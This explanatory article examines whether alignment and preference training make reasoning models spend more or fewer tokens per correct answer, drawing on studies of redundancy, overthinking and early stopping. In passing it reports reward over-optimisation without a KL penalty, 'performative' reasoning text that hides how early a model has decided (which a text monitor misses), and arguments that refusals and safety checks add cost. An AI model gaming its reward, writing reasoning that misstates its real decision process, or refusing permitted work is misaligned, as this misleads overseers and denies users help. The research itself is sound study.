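# Does preference and alignment training make reasoning models more or less compute efficient?

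## Reasoning tokens, training stages and the question of alignment's cost

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before answering. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Reasoning tokens are the ones a model generates before its final answer, and together they form its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Alignment training is any training meant to make a model behave as people want, such as by helping users, acknowledging the limits of its knowledge, and refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have asked since at least 2021 how much alignment training reduces a model's abilities. For reasoning models, a new form of this question is whether alignment training increases or decreases the number of tokens a model uses to solve a problem correctly.

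### What a reasoning token costs

o1, an early reasoning model from the company OpenAI, learned to write its long internal chain of thought through reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *o1* page. (In reinforcement learning a model tries out responses, each response gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.) A request to a more recent model can produce anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, by the account in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers. Customers never see the raw text, but they pay for it at the rate for output. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens went on reasoning, which leaves 162 for the answer. A customer who sets the output limit too low can even pay for a trace that runs out before any answer appears.

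Compute grows with the number of tokens because the network runs again for each new token, and each run draws on everything written so far. Waiting time and billing both depend on the total number of tokens, which is why *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, counts reasoning and answer tokens together. On OpenAI's *Pricing* page of September 2026, output tokens from the company's reasoning models cost four to eight times as much as input tokens. The software developer Willison (2026) reported in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens costs 40 cents.

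Reasoning tokens improve accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares the same weights of a small open model, Qwen-4B, with thinking on and off. Turning thinking on raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and the average response length from 1,943 tokens to 8,728. To measure how much of the extra text was needed, researchers use the redundancy ratio, which is the share of steps they can cut from the end of a correct reasoning trace with the model still answering correctly.

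### How developers train a reasoning model

Every model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the classic order of the stages that follow. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

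For a reasoning model, the examples in supervised fine-tuning are whole reasoning traces, often written by a stronger model. Developers also add correctness-reward training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as matching a known number or passing code tests. Some developers run preference training before correctness-reward training, some run it after, and some mix the two. A later stage can lengthen or shorten the traces that an earlier stage produced, so nobody can tell from the finished model alone which stage raised or lowered its token count.

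A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out in their survey of the field. It turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made.

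RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, then trains the language model to raise this quantity, averaged over prompts and responses:

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The subtracted term keeps the model close to the reference copy, and β sets how close. Without this term, training would push the model towards responses that the reward model scores too highly.

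DPO, direct preference optimization, does away with the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, and one can rearrange that solution to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities: β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two responses answer the same prompt, the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute straight from pairs of preferred (y_w) and rejected (y_l) responses:

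−log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Lowering the loss widens the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method common in correctness-reward training. It scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and two attempts pass the automatic check. The average score is 0.25, so training makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. The usual form also divides each attempt's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which gives each correct attempt a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

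None of these objectives directly rewards brevity. Unless the developer adds a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer responses, any change in trace length is an indirect effect. For example, traces may get shorter because the preferred responses happened to be shorter.

### Tokens per correct answer

Tokens per correct answer is a better measure of efficiency than length alone, because a model can use fewer tokens but also solve fewer problems. The measure is the total number of tokens used on a set of problems divided by the number solved. Suppose model A uses 5,000 tokens on each of 100 problems and solves 80. That makes 500,000 tokens for 80 correct answers, or 6,250 per correct answer. Model B uses 4,000 tokens on each problem but solves only 60, which comes to about 6,667 per correct answer, so it is less efficient even though its responses are shorter.

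Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the inverse of this measure, correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens. They divide total correct answers by total tokens and warn against averaging the ratio across problems, because that gives short, lucky successes too much weight. If one solved problem took 100 tokens and another took 10,000, the totals give 5,050 tokens per correct answer, while averaging the two problems' rates of correct answers per token gives the equivalent of about 200.

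Their tests on CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles about the changing states of several people, show how far accuracy and efficiency can diverge. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy and length figures. The two tests differ, so results are comparable only within each source.

| Model | Solved | Average tokens | Tokens per correct answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 6,897 | about 7,500 | Kaiser and colleagues |
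| o3 | 89% | 5,869 | about 6,600 | Kaiser and colleagues |
| o4-mini | 76% | 6,232 | about 8,200 | Kaiser and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 14,416 | about 19,200 | Kaiser and colleagues |
| Qwen-4B, thinking on | 77.1% | 8,728 | about 11,300 | *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* |
| Qwen-4B, thinking off | 53.0% | 1,943 | about 3,700 | *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* |

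Kaiser and colleagues also split accuracy into how often a model finishes within its token budget and how often it is right when it does finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually right when it finished but often hit the limit. A training method could therefore reduce tokens per correct answer by shortening traces, finishing more of them within the budget, or getting more of the finished ones right.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines a monetary version of the measure, cost-of-pass, as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so a correct answer costs twice the price of an attempt. This assumes that attempts are independent. If a model can't solve a problem at all, the cost is infinite.

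The Qwen rows show why tokens per correct answer should always be read alongside accuracy. Thinking mode solves 24 more problems in every hundred, using roughly 28,000 extra tokens for each additional one. It uses three times as many tokens per correct answer as non-thinking mode, but a user who needs those 24 solutions cannot count on getting them by running non-thinking mode again.

Token counts are also an incomplete measure of compute. Kaiser and colleagues point out that they don't measure energy, elapsed time or arithmetic operations, and a token from a large model takes more compute to produce than one from a small model. The cleanest comparison is between versions of the same model before and after some training, because the compute per token hardly changes.

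All of this is inference compute, which recurs with every request, while training happens once. Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning of their largest model and 60 for its reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, so alignment added less than 2% to the pretraining compute. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day.) The share may be quite different in a current reasoning model. Even so, alignment training is spread over all the requests the model later serves, while an extra thousand tokens per answer adds compute to each of them.

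### The alignment tax and its opposite

The older expectation is that alignment makes models less capable. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic called this possible loss a "tax". They tested for it with a long prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. With the prompt, small models wrote worse Python code, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. Models of every size did slightly worse on Lambada, a word-prediction test.

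Actual preference training had similar results. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models got worse at reading comprehension and at translation from French, and recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found severe alignment taxes on small models but "alignment bonuses" at 13 and 52 billion parameters, where RLHF improved scores on tasks given without examples. They warned that research on small models alone could mislead. This applies to much of the work on token counts, which often uses models of a few billion parameters.

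These experiments measured accuracy. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed measuring lost performance as extra inference compute. His *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates lost performance from development cost and delay before release. If an aligned model needs T% more compute to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. Having to generate two responses every time and keep the better one is a 100% tax. Needing four responses on a tenth of tasks is a 30% tax (Leike wrote 40%, which counts the first response as extra). He thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. By this measure, a model that reaches its old accuracy with 20% fewer tokens after alignment training has a tax of minus 20%.

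The usual view is that the alignment tax can't fall below zero. The *Alignment Tax* page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, gives a range from "No Tax", where alignment loses no performance, to "Max Tax", where it loses all of it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that the tax can be negative because some techniques make a system more capable by making it more aligned. Its main example is RLHF. GPT-4 is far more useful than the raw model underneath it, and all the leading laboratories adopted RLHF, probably because they couldn't compete without it.

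Commenters on that essay were not persuaded. One granted that RLHF might take few resources to set up but thought it was bound to have some drawback at runtime, because an agent that checks an action's ethical consequences as well as its efficacy takes slightly longer, and refusals make a system less useful. The commenter also suspected that a model would be even more capable if raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness.

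Much of this dispute is about which baseline to use. RLHF plainly improves on a raw pretrained model, but the safety part of alignment may well make a model somewhat worse than one trained just as hard for helpfulness alone. The second comparison is the informative one for token counts, but it is harder to find.

### Five claims about tokens

Alignment might make a reasoning model use fewer tokens, because an aligned model does what the user wants and no more. It is at least as plausible that alignment makes the model use more tokens, because it gives the model extra things to check. The answer can depend on how alignment is defined. Askell and colleagues describe a helpful assistant as one that does its task "as concisely and efficiently as possible", and an honest one as right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. If concision is part of alignment, aligned models are more concise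 by definition, and the remaining question is whether the other parts of alignment, such as honesty, also save tokens.

Product announcements cannot settle whether alignment training makes reasoning models more or less compute efficient. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens, but a new release can change the base model, the data and the rewards at once. A fair test trains the same base model with and without the alignment goal and keeps any length penalty the same in both. The broad idea divides into five claims that such tests could support or refute.

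1. Preference training removes padding. If people choose the tighter of two equally good responses, RLHF and DPO should shorten what a model writes. If they take length for thoroughness, the effect reverses. And if they see only final answers, their choices bear on the trace at one remove.

2. Calibration tells a model when to stop. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often a model is right. A calibrated model that reports 95% confidence halfway through a trace has little to gain from the other half. The saving depends on something acting on the number, either the model itself or a rule outside it.

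3. Honesty ends hopeless attempts. Kaiser and colleagues found that wrong answers which ran to completion were 1.23 times as long as correct ones, so failures are a good place to save. If model A above gave up on its 20 failures after 500 tokens each, its tokens per correct answer would fall from 6,250 to 5,125. If it also gave up on ten problems it would have solved, the figure would still be only 5,214, with accuracy down from 80% to 70%.

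4. Safety training changes the amount of deliberation, in one direction or the other. A quick refusal is cheap, while a trace that weighs whether a request is harmful is not. There may be an indirect cost as well, the safety tax, a loss of reasoning ability that raises tokens per correct answer even at constant length.

5. Training a model to keep to its goal prevents detours. This matters most for agents, models that work through many steps with tools, where one wrong turn can cost thousands of tokens before the model gets back to the task. The counter-claim is that keeping to a goal means restating and rechecking it, which adds tokens at every step, including the steps where the model would never have strayed.

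## How much of a reasoning trace is wasted

Alignment training can shorten a model's reasoning without reducing its accuracy only if some of that reasoning is unnecessary. Researchers estimate how much is unnecessary by interrupting a model partway through its reasoning and asking for the answer. By this method, most of a typical correct trace is unnecessary on school and competition mathematics. The estimate is lower for harder problems, and drops much further when a different model is given the unfinished trace.

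### Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, start from a trace that ended in the right answer and split it into N steps. They keep only the first step, insert the marker that normally ends the model's thinking, and make the model answer at once. They repeat this with the first two steps, the first three, and so on. The smallest number of steps that produces the right answer is k*, and the redundancy ratio is

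1 − k*/N

Suppose a trace has 20 steps, and the model's forced answer is wrong after each of the first three steps but right after the fourth. Then k* = 4 and the ratio is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, so the model could have skipped the last 80% of its steps. Because k* depends only on the first right answer, the ratio would still be 0.8 if the forced answer became wrong after step 5 and right again after step 12.

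A step is a paragraph, or a part of one that begins with a word such as "Wait", "So" or "Alternatively". Counting words instead of steps changes the average ratio by less than five percentage points, so the step ratio is a reasonable estimate of the token ratio.

The team tested four open models on 60 grade-school problems from the GSM8K test and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. Each model attempted each problem three times, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 ended in the right answer, and only those count towards the ratio. The team then gave the same shortened traces to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, and recalculated the ratio from its answers.

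| Model | Test | Average steps | Ratio from the model's own answers | Ratio from GPT-4o-mini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
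| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

Measured by the models' own answers, the ratio ranges from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight rows, the median k* is 1, so the first step was enough in at least half of the correct traces. The exact values are somewhat uncertain. In a separate check on how they split the traces, Zhai and colleagues report about 76% for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, seven points above their main result, and don't explain the difference.

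When asked for the domain of log x², DeepSeek-R1 found the answer, that x can be anything except zero, in the first of 86 steps. It used the other 85 to derive the same answer repeatedly, consider whether "log" meant the natural logarithm, and try reading the expression as a logarithm to base x. On a base-conversion problem, however, the same model needed all 45 of the steps it took.

Less of the trace is redundant on harder problems. From the easiest to the hardest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, DeepSeek-R1's ratio falls from 71.5% to 58.9%, and R1-Distill-7B's falls from 73.1% to 46.1%. The ratios in the table give a short trace on an easy problem the same weight as a long trace on a hard one, but users pay for the total. Dividing the average k* by the average number of steps, and subtracting the result from 1, gives the redundant share of all the steps written. On MATH-500 that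 share is 64% for DeepSeek-R1, 84% for QwQ-32B and 85% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which is five to seven points below the ratios in the table.

The calculation excludes the 640 failed traces, which probably include some of those that used the most compute. When Zhai and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 responses by length, the longest tenth averaged about 4,500 words and only 44% were right, compared with 93% of responses of 250 to 320 words.

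The team also deleted single steps from correct traces and found that at least 91% of the steps were dispensable for every model on both tests. This is weaker evidence of waste than it seems, because a later step may repeat the deleted one and the end of a trace usually contains the answer. With QwQ-32B, the last few steps alone were enough to recover the answer every time.

### Why an outside reader needs more of the trace

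For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, the ratio drops from 91% to 31% when GPT-4o-mini gives the answers. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting an answer from text in its own style. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that Qwen3 can solve many of these problems from the question alone, whatever the first step contains.

The method cannot detect when a question needs no reasoning, because k starts at 1 and the model never has to answer without any. If the model could have answered immediately, k* is 1, and a 50-step trace gets a ratio of 98% even if its first step only restates the question. All 50 steps are wasted, but the high ratio doesn't show that the first step contained the solution or that the model kept going after reaching it. The remedy also differs, because such a question needs thinking mode turned off rather than a better stopping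 point.

Such questions are common in the tests that researchers use. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, ran the largest Qwen3 model on GSM8K with thinking off, and it solved 75% of the problems in an average of 118 words. With thinking on, it solved 91.5% in an average of 1,022 words. Across the 14 models they tested, thinking made responses to simple questions five to twenty times as long, often with little or no gain in accuracy. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic mathematics. The reasoning models wrote 18 times as many tokens as the others and were sometimes less accurate.

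Ability can't fully explain the gap, though. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than Qwen3-30B-Thinking, yet its two ratios on MATH-500 differ by only 11 points. GPT-4o-mini's ratio is also an imperfect measure. The model may fail to finish an argument that already contains everything necessary, which would make the ratio too low, or solve the problem unaided, which would make it too high. Its answers are probably the better guide to how early the written text contains a solution. The reasoning model's own answers matter more for compute use, since that model has to respond.

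### When the right answer first appears

*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure that needs no forced answers. The Ratio of the First Correct Step is the position of the first step that contains the right answer, divided by the total number of steps. A ratio of 1 means the answer first appeared in the last step, and a lower ratio means more of the trace followed it. In the paper's example, a model derived the right answer in 500 tokens and then wrote another 452, so 47% of the trace came after the answer.

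They applied the measure to three small models on MATH-500, and more than half of each model's correct responses continued after the answer had appeared. DeepScaleR, a version of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with additional training, did no better than the original on this measure. This fits the argument of Zhai and colleagues that rewards based only on correctness give a model no incentive to stop once it has reached the answer.

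Estimates of waste based on the position of the first correct step can be too low or too high. A model may have enough information to answer long before it writes the answer down, so some waste goes uncounted. The right number may also appear early as a guess or an intermediate result, which makes the later steps that justify it look redundant.

Some traces reach the right answer and then end in a wrong one, and neither this measure nor the redundancy ratio covers them. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this harmful overthinking in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They distinguish it from verbose overthinking, where the extra text doesn't change the answer. Like Zhai and colleagues, they force an answer after every step, but they also test the model with no reasoning and keep the failed traces. The table gives their results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME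 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopping at the first right answer | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

On AIME 2025, Qwen3's traces averaged 373 steps, and stopping at the first right answer would have cut that to 30. Nobody can build this stopping rule, because it requires the answer key, but a model that could stop there would use a fraction of the tokens and gain far more accuracy than it would from most training methods.

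The third column also gives the model many attempts. A GPQA question has four options, and a model that switches among them for 125 steps will probably reach the right one at some point, even by chance. Caldarella and colleagues reply that random switching should produce more harmful overthinking on multiple-choice questions, but in their tests of models that read images, it was more common on questions without answer options (24% of solved samples against 11%). The AIME results are harder to attribute to luck because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but the competition has only 30 problems.

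Some of the losses are clearly real. In one trace, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, although it had explained that herring would increase. Among 4,842 harmful traces from models that read images, misread images and faulty logic caused most of the damage. Arithmetic slips were not the main cause for any model on any test.

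Harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer and then loses it, increases tokens per correct answer because it adds tokens and reduces the number of problems solved. Shortening the trace doesn't necessarily prevent it. Caldarella and colleagues stopped a model once its forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. This halved the average trace length but raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10% to 18% of problems. Some models that leave the right answer return to it if they are allowed to finish the trace.

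### What the extra steps contain

Zhang and colleagues examined the extra text with their TRACE method, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide a trace into sub-thoughts, stretches of text that each reach an answer. Gemini then labels how each sub-thought relates to an earlier one. A sub-thought may verify the previous answer, correct it, return to an abandoned path or try a new approach. The team uses the labels to draw a graph with one node for each distinct answer, then merges the graphs of similar questions to find common patterns.

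Two patterns dominated when a model produced at least three intermediate answers. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, tended to explore, moving among candidate answers and sometimes rejecting a correct one. Qwen3-32B and two other models converged slowly on a final answer, usually the best they had found, and then verified it repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-exploration and over-verification are the main causes of overthinking.

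They propose that overthinking begins when one more sub-thought adds less accuracy than a chosen threshold. On a set of date calculations, the largest Qwen3 model and Qwen3-32B both reached that point after eight sub-thoughts. When the largest model was made to answer after its eighth sub-thought, it was right 63.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 62.1% after the ninth and 52.9% when it was left to finish on its own. Qwen3-32B's accuracy at the same three points was 84.8%, 85.1% and 83.8%.

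This definition improves on the redundancy ratio by including the problems that the model gets wrong, but it relies on averages. Eight sub-thoughts may be too many for one date problem and too few for the next, and an average can barely change even when the model corrects many mistakes, if it makes as many new ones. The analysis also relies on one model to label another model's text, and the labels describe that text without showing that it could be removed harmlessly.

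In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict a model's final answer on multiple-choice questions. They compared the probes with forced answers and with a monitor, a separate language model that read the unfinished trace and judged whether the first model had committed to an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, which consists mostly of recall questions, the probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS long before the monitor could find them in the text. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, even though the probe had assigned more than 90% probability to its eventual answer before the reasoning began. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

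Performative reasoning is measured here as the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improve as the trace gets longer. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference averaged 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, where the written reasoning and the internal prediction progressed at nearly the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so much of its text on hard questions may still be performative.

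Unlike the measures that need an answer key, a developer can use a probe while the model is working. But the probe predicts the model's answer, which may be wrong. An early, confident prediction may mean that the rest of the trace is unnecessary, or that the model is about to repeat a mistake it could have caught.

### The value of checking

Most of these measures rely on hindsight. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 90 problems out of 100, and checking each answer takes 1,000 tokens and corrects the other ten. Every measure based on the first right answer would count 90,000 of the 100,000 checking tokens as waste, because they change nothing, but a model that stopped checking would lose ten correct answers. It can skip the unneeded checks without losing correct answers only if it can tell which of its first answers are doubtful.

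When Zhang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after two consecutive verifications on date problems, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 68.9% and its average output from 4,000 words to 1,874. Allowing a third verification raised accuracy to 80.2% and average output to 2,463 words. The third check therefore took roughly 5,200 words for each additional problem solved, a little more than the 4,800 words per correct answer the model used without early stopping. Although the third check is redundant in most traces, it produced about as many correct answers per word as the model's full traces did. For the largest Qwen3 model, by contrast, stopping after two verifications halved the output and raised accuracy from 52.9% to 62.2%.

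Boppana and colleagues found some evidence that models reconsider more when they are less certain. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. In one of the less certain traces, the task was to predict what a line of code prints in Python 3. The model settled on an option that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence reached 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions and corrected its answer. Stopping at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

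How much extra reasoning is worth also depends on the task. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) divide the accuracy gained from reasoning, in percentage points, by the multiple of tokens used. A gain of five points for five times the tokens scores 1, which they treat as the break-even point, though they acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary. By the same formula, the Qwen-4B comparison in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* scores about 5.4, from a gain of 24.1 points for 4.5 times the tokens.

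Across 151 test runs on seven benchmarks, Wani and colleagues found the highest average scores on AIME 2025, and averages above 1 for programming and for following detailed instructions. Scores were low on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Their explanation is that reasoning helps when each step depends on the one before, and that a model cannot recover a missing fact by thinking longer. For the same reason, a redundancy ratio measured on GSM8K or MMLU-Redux doesn't apply to a long programming task, where the steps are more likely to depend on each other.

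### Whether newer models waste less

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025. For the commercial models of late 2026, the evidence consists mainly of total token counts. Some of these models get the same results with far fewer tokens than the models they replace, while others use more.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Claude Fable 5 and scored four points higher on the company's index of tests. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 with about a third of the tokens. The index used different tests by then, so scores are comparable only within a row of this table.

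| Comparison | Output tokens | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, maximum effort | about 1.7 to 1 | 66 and 62 |
| Fable 5.1, maximum and low effort | 143.7 million and 13.1 million for the whole index | 66 and 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 27,000 and 78,000 per task | 53 and 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, coding agents at maximum effort | about 1 to 3 per task | 62 and 55 |

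The lead in token efficiency has changed. On an older version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens, compared with 81 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 92 million for Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Comparing a model with itself at different effort settings reveals more about waste than the rankings do. Fable 5.1 at low effort gets 58 of its 66 points with an eleventh of the tokens. Wani and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-5.5, where moving from high to extra-high effort added 0.3 points on GPQA-Diamond and 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On basic mathematics, Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models gained nothing from higher effort. So current models can still write a lot of text for little gain, although users now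 have some control over it.

Fewer tokens do not always mean less waste. On a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45. Astra's rating was about 45 points lower, so some of the work it left out was evidently useful.

A stricter comparison uses only problems that every model solved, so that a model can't look efficient by giving up. *Ring-Zero* (2026) compares its trillion-parameter model with four others this way on AIME problems. Its model averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any other. The paper attributes this to fewer redundant exploratory steps, but terser writing could also lower the token count. The problems that all five models solved are also likely to be the easier ones.

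Token counts from different companies are also not fully comparable, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way and the compute behind a token varies. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) therefore measures compute in arithmetic operations per correct answer. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports that its model generates text up to 5.9 times as fast as an open model of similar accuracy, for inputs and outputs of the same length. Two models with equal token counts can thus differ several times over in running cost.

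These comparisons, like product announcements, can't isolate the effect of alignment training. They also don't measure redundancy, and outside researchers can't measure it for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning trace.

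## Stopping the reasoning early

Early exit stops a model's reasoning at inference time once a signal suggests that further reasoning would not improve the answer. It does not change the model's weights, so its savings come from the stopping rule rather than alignment training, but it is one way to use better calibration to save tokens. In tests on open models, mostly on mathematics, the better rules remove a quarter to a third of the tokens and lose at most about one point of accuracy. Rules that wait for the same answer to recur do much worse. On some tasks, a fixed limit on reasoning length works better than the more elaborate rules.

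### The steps of an early exit

Most early-exit rules run the same loop:

1. Let the model reason until the next checkpoint. Checkpoints may come at fixed intervals, such as every 64 tokens, at the end of each sentence, or at words such as "Wait" that often open a new line of thought.
2. Read a signal of whether the model has reasoned enough.
3. Compare the signal with a threshold. If it falls short, let the model carry on from the same place.
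4. If it passes, insert the marker that closes the thinking phase and ask for the answer.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-32B solves a problem about two people whose ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The problem asks how old the older person will be in ten years, and the correct answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and the researchers made it answer at seven points during that reasoning.

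| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Stopping at 512 tokens halves the reasoning and still gives the correct answer, but stopping as soon as two answers agree gives the wrong one, 99, which is the elder's present age.

### What the rules look at

DEER, a method from 2025, decides when to stop reasoning based on the model's confidence in a trial answer. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", DEER has it give an answer and calculates its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens. Models are often confident in wrong answers, so for Qwen3 models DEER also requires the model to choose to end its thinking after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500. Confidence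 alone gave the lowest accuracy, and the model's choice to end its thinking did better. Training that makes confidence more reliable should therefore improve stopping rules that rely on it.

Other rules prompt the model for an answer at regular intervals and stop its reasoning when several answers in a row match. The best known is CertaIndex, whose default setting requires three matching answers with no hedging words such as "wait".

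*LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) needs no trial answers while the model is working. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to read the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token, whenever the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To get training examples, they cut traces on competition mathematics problems at each of these words, made the model answer, and recorded whether the answer was right. They trained one probe per model and used it unchanged on every test, including one of common-sense questions.

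*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer by forcing an answer after every sentence of reasoning and tracking the model's confidence in it. Confidence tends to make one large jump, and the sentence that produces it is the commitment boundary. In traces from the smaller GPT-OSS model on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Google's Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the test, and GPT-OSS after 43–68%.

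To check that the text after the boundary matters less, the team changed a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS traces on AIME 2025. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when the changes came after the boundary, and 61% of the time when they came before it and the rest of the trace was left out. The team then trained a probe to tell from hidden states whether the model has no answer yet, a passing guess, or its final answer.

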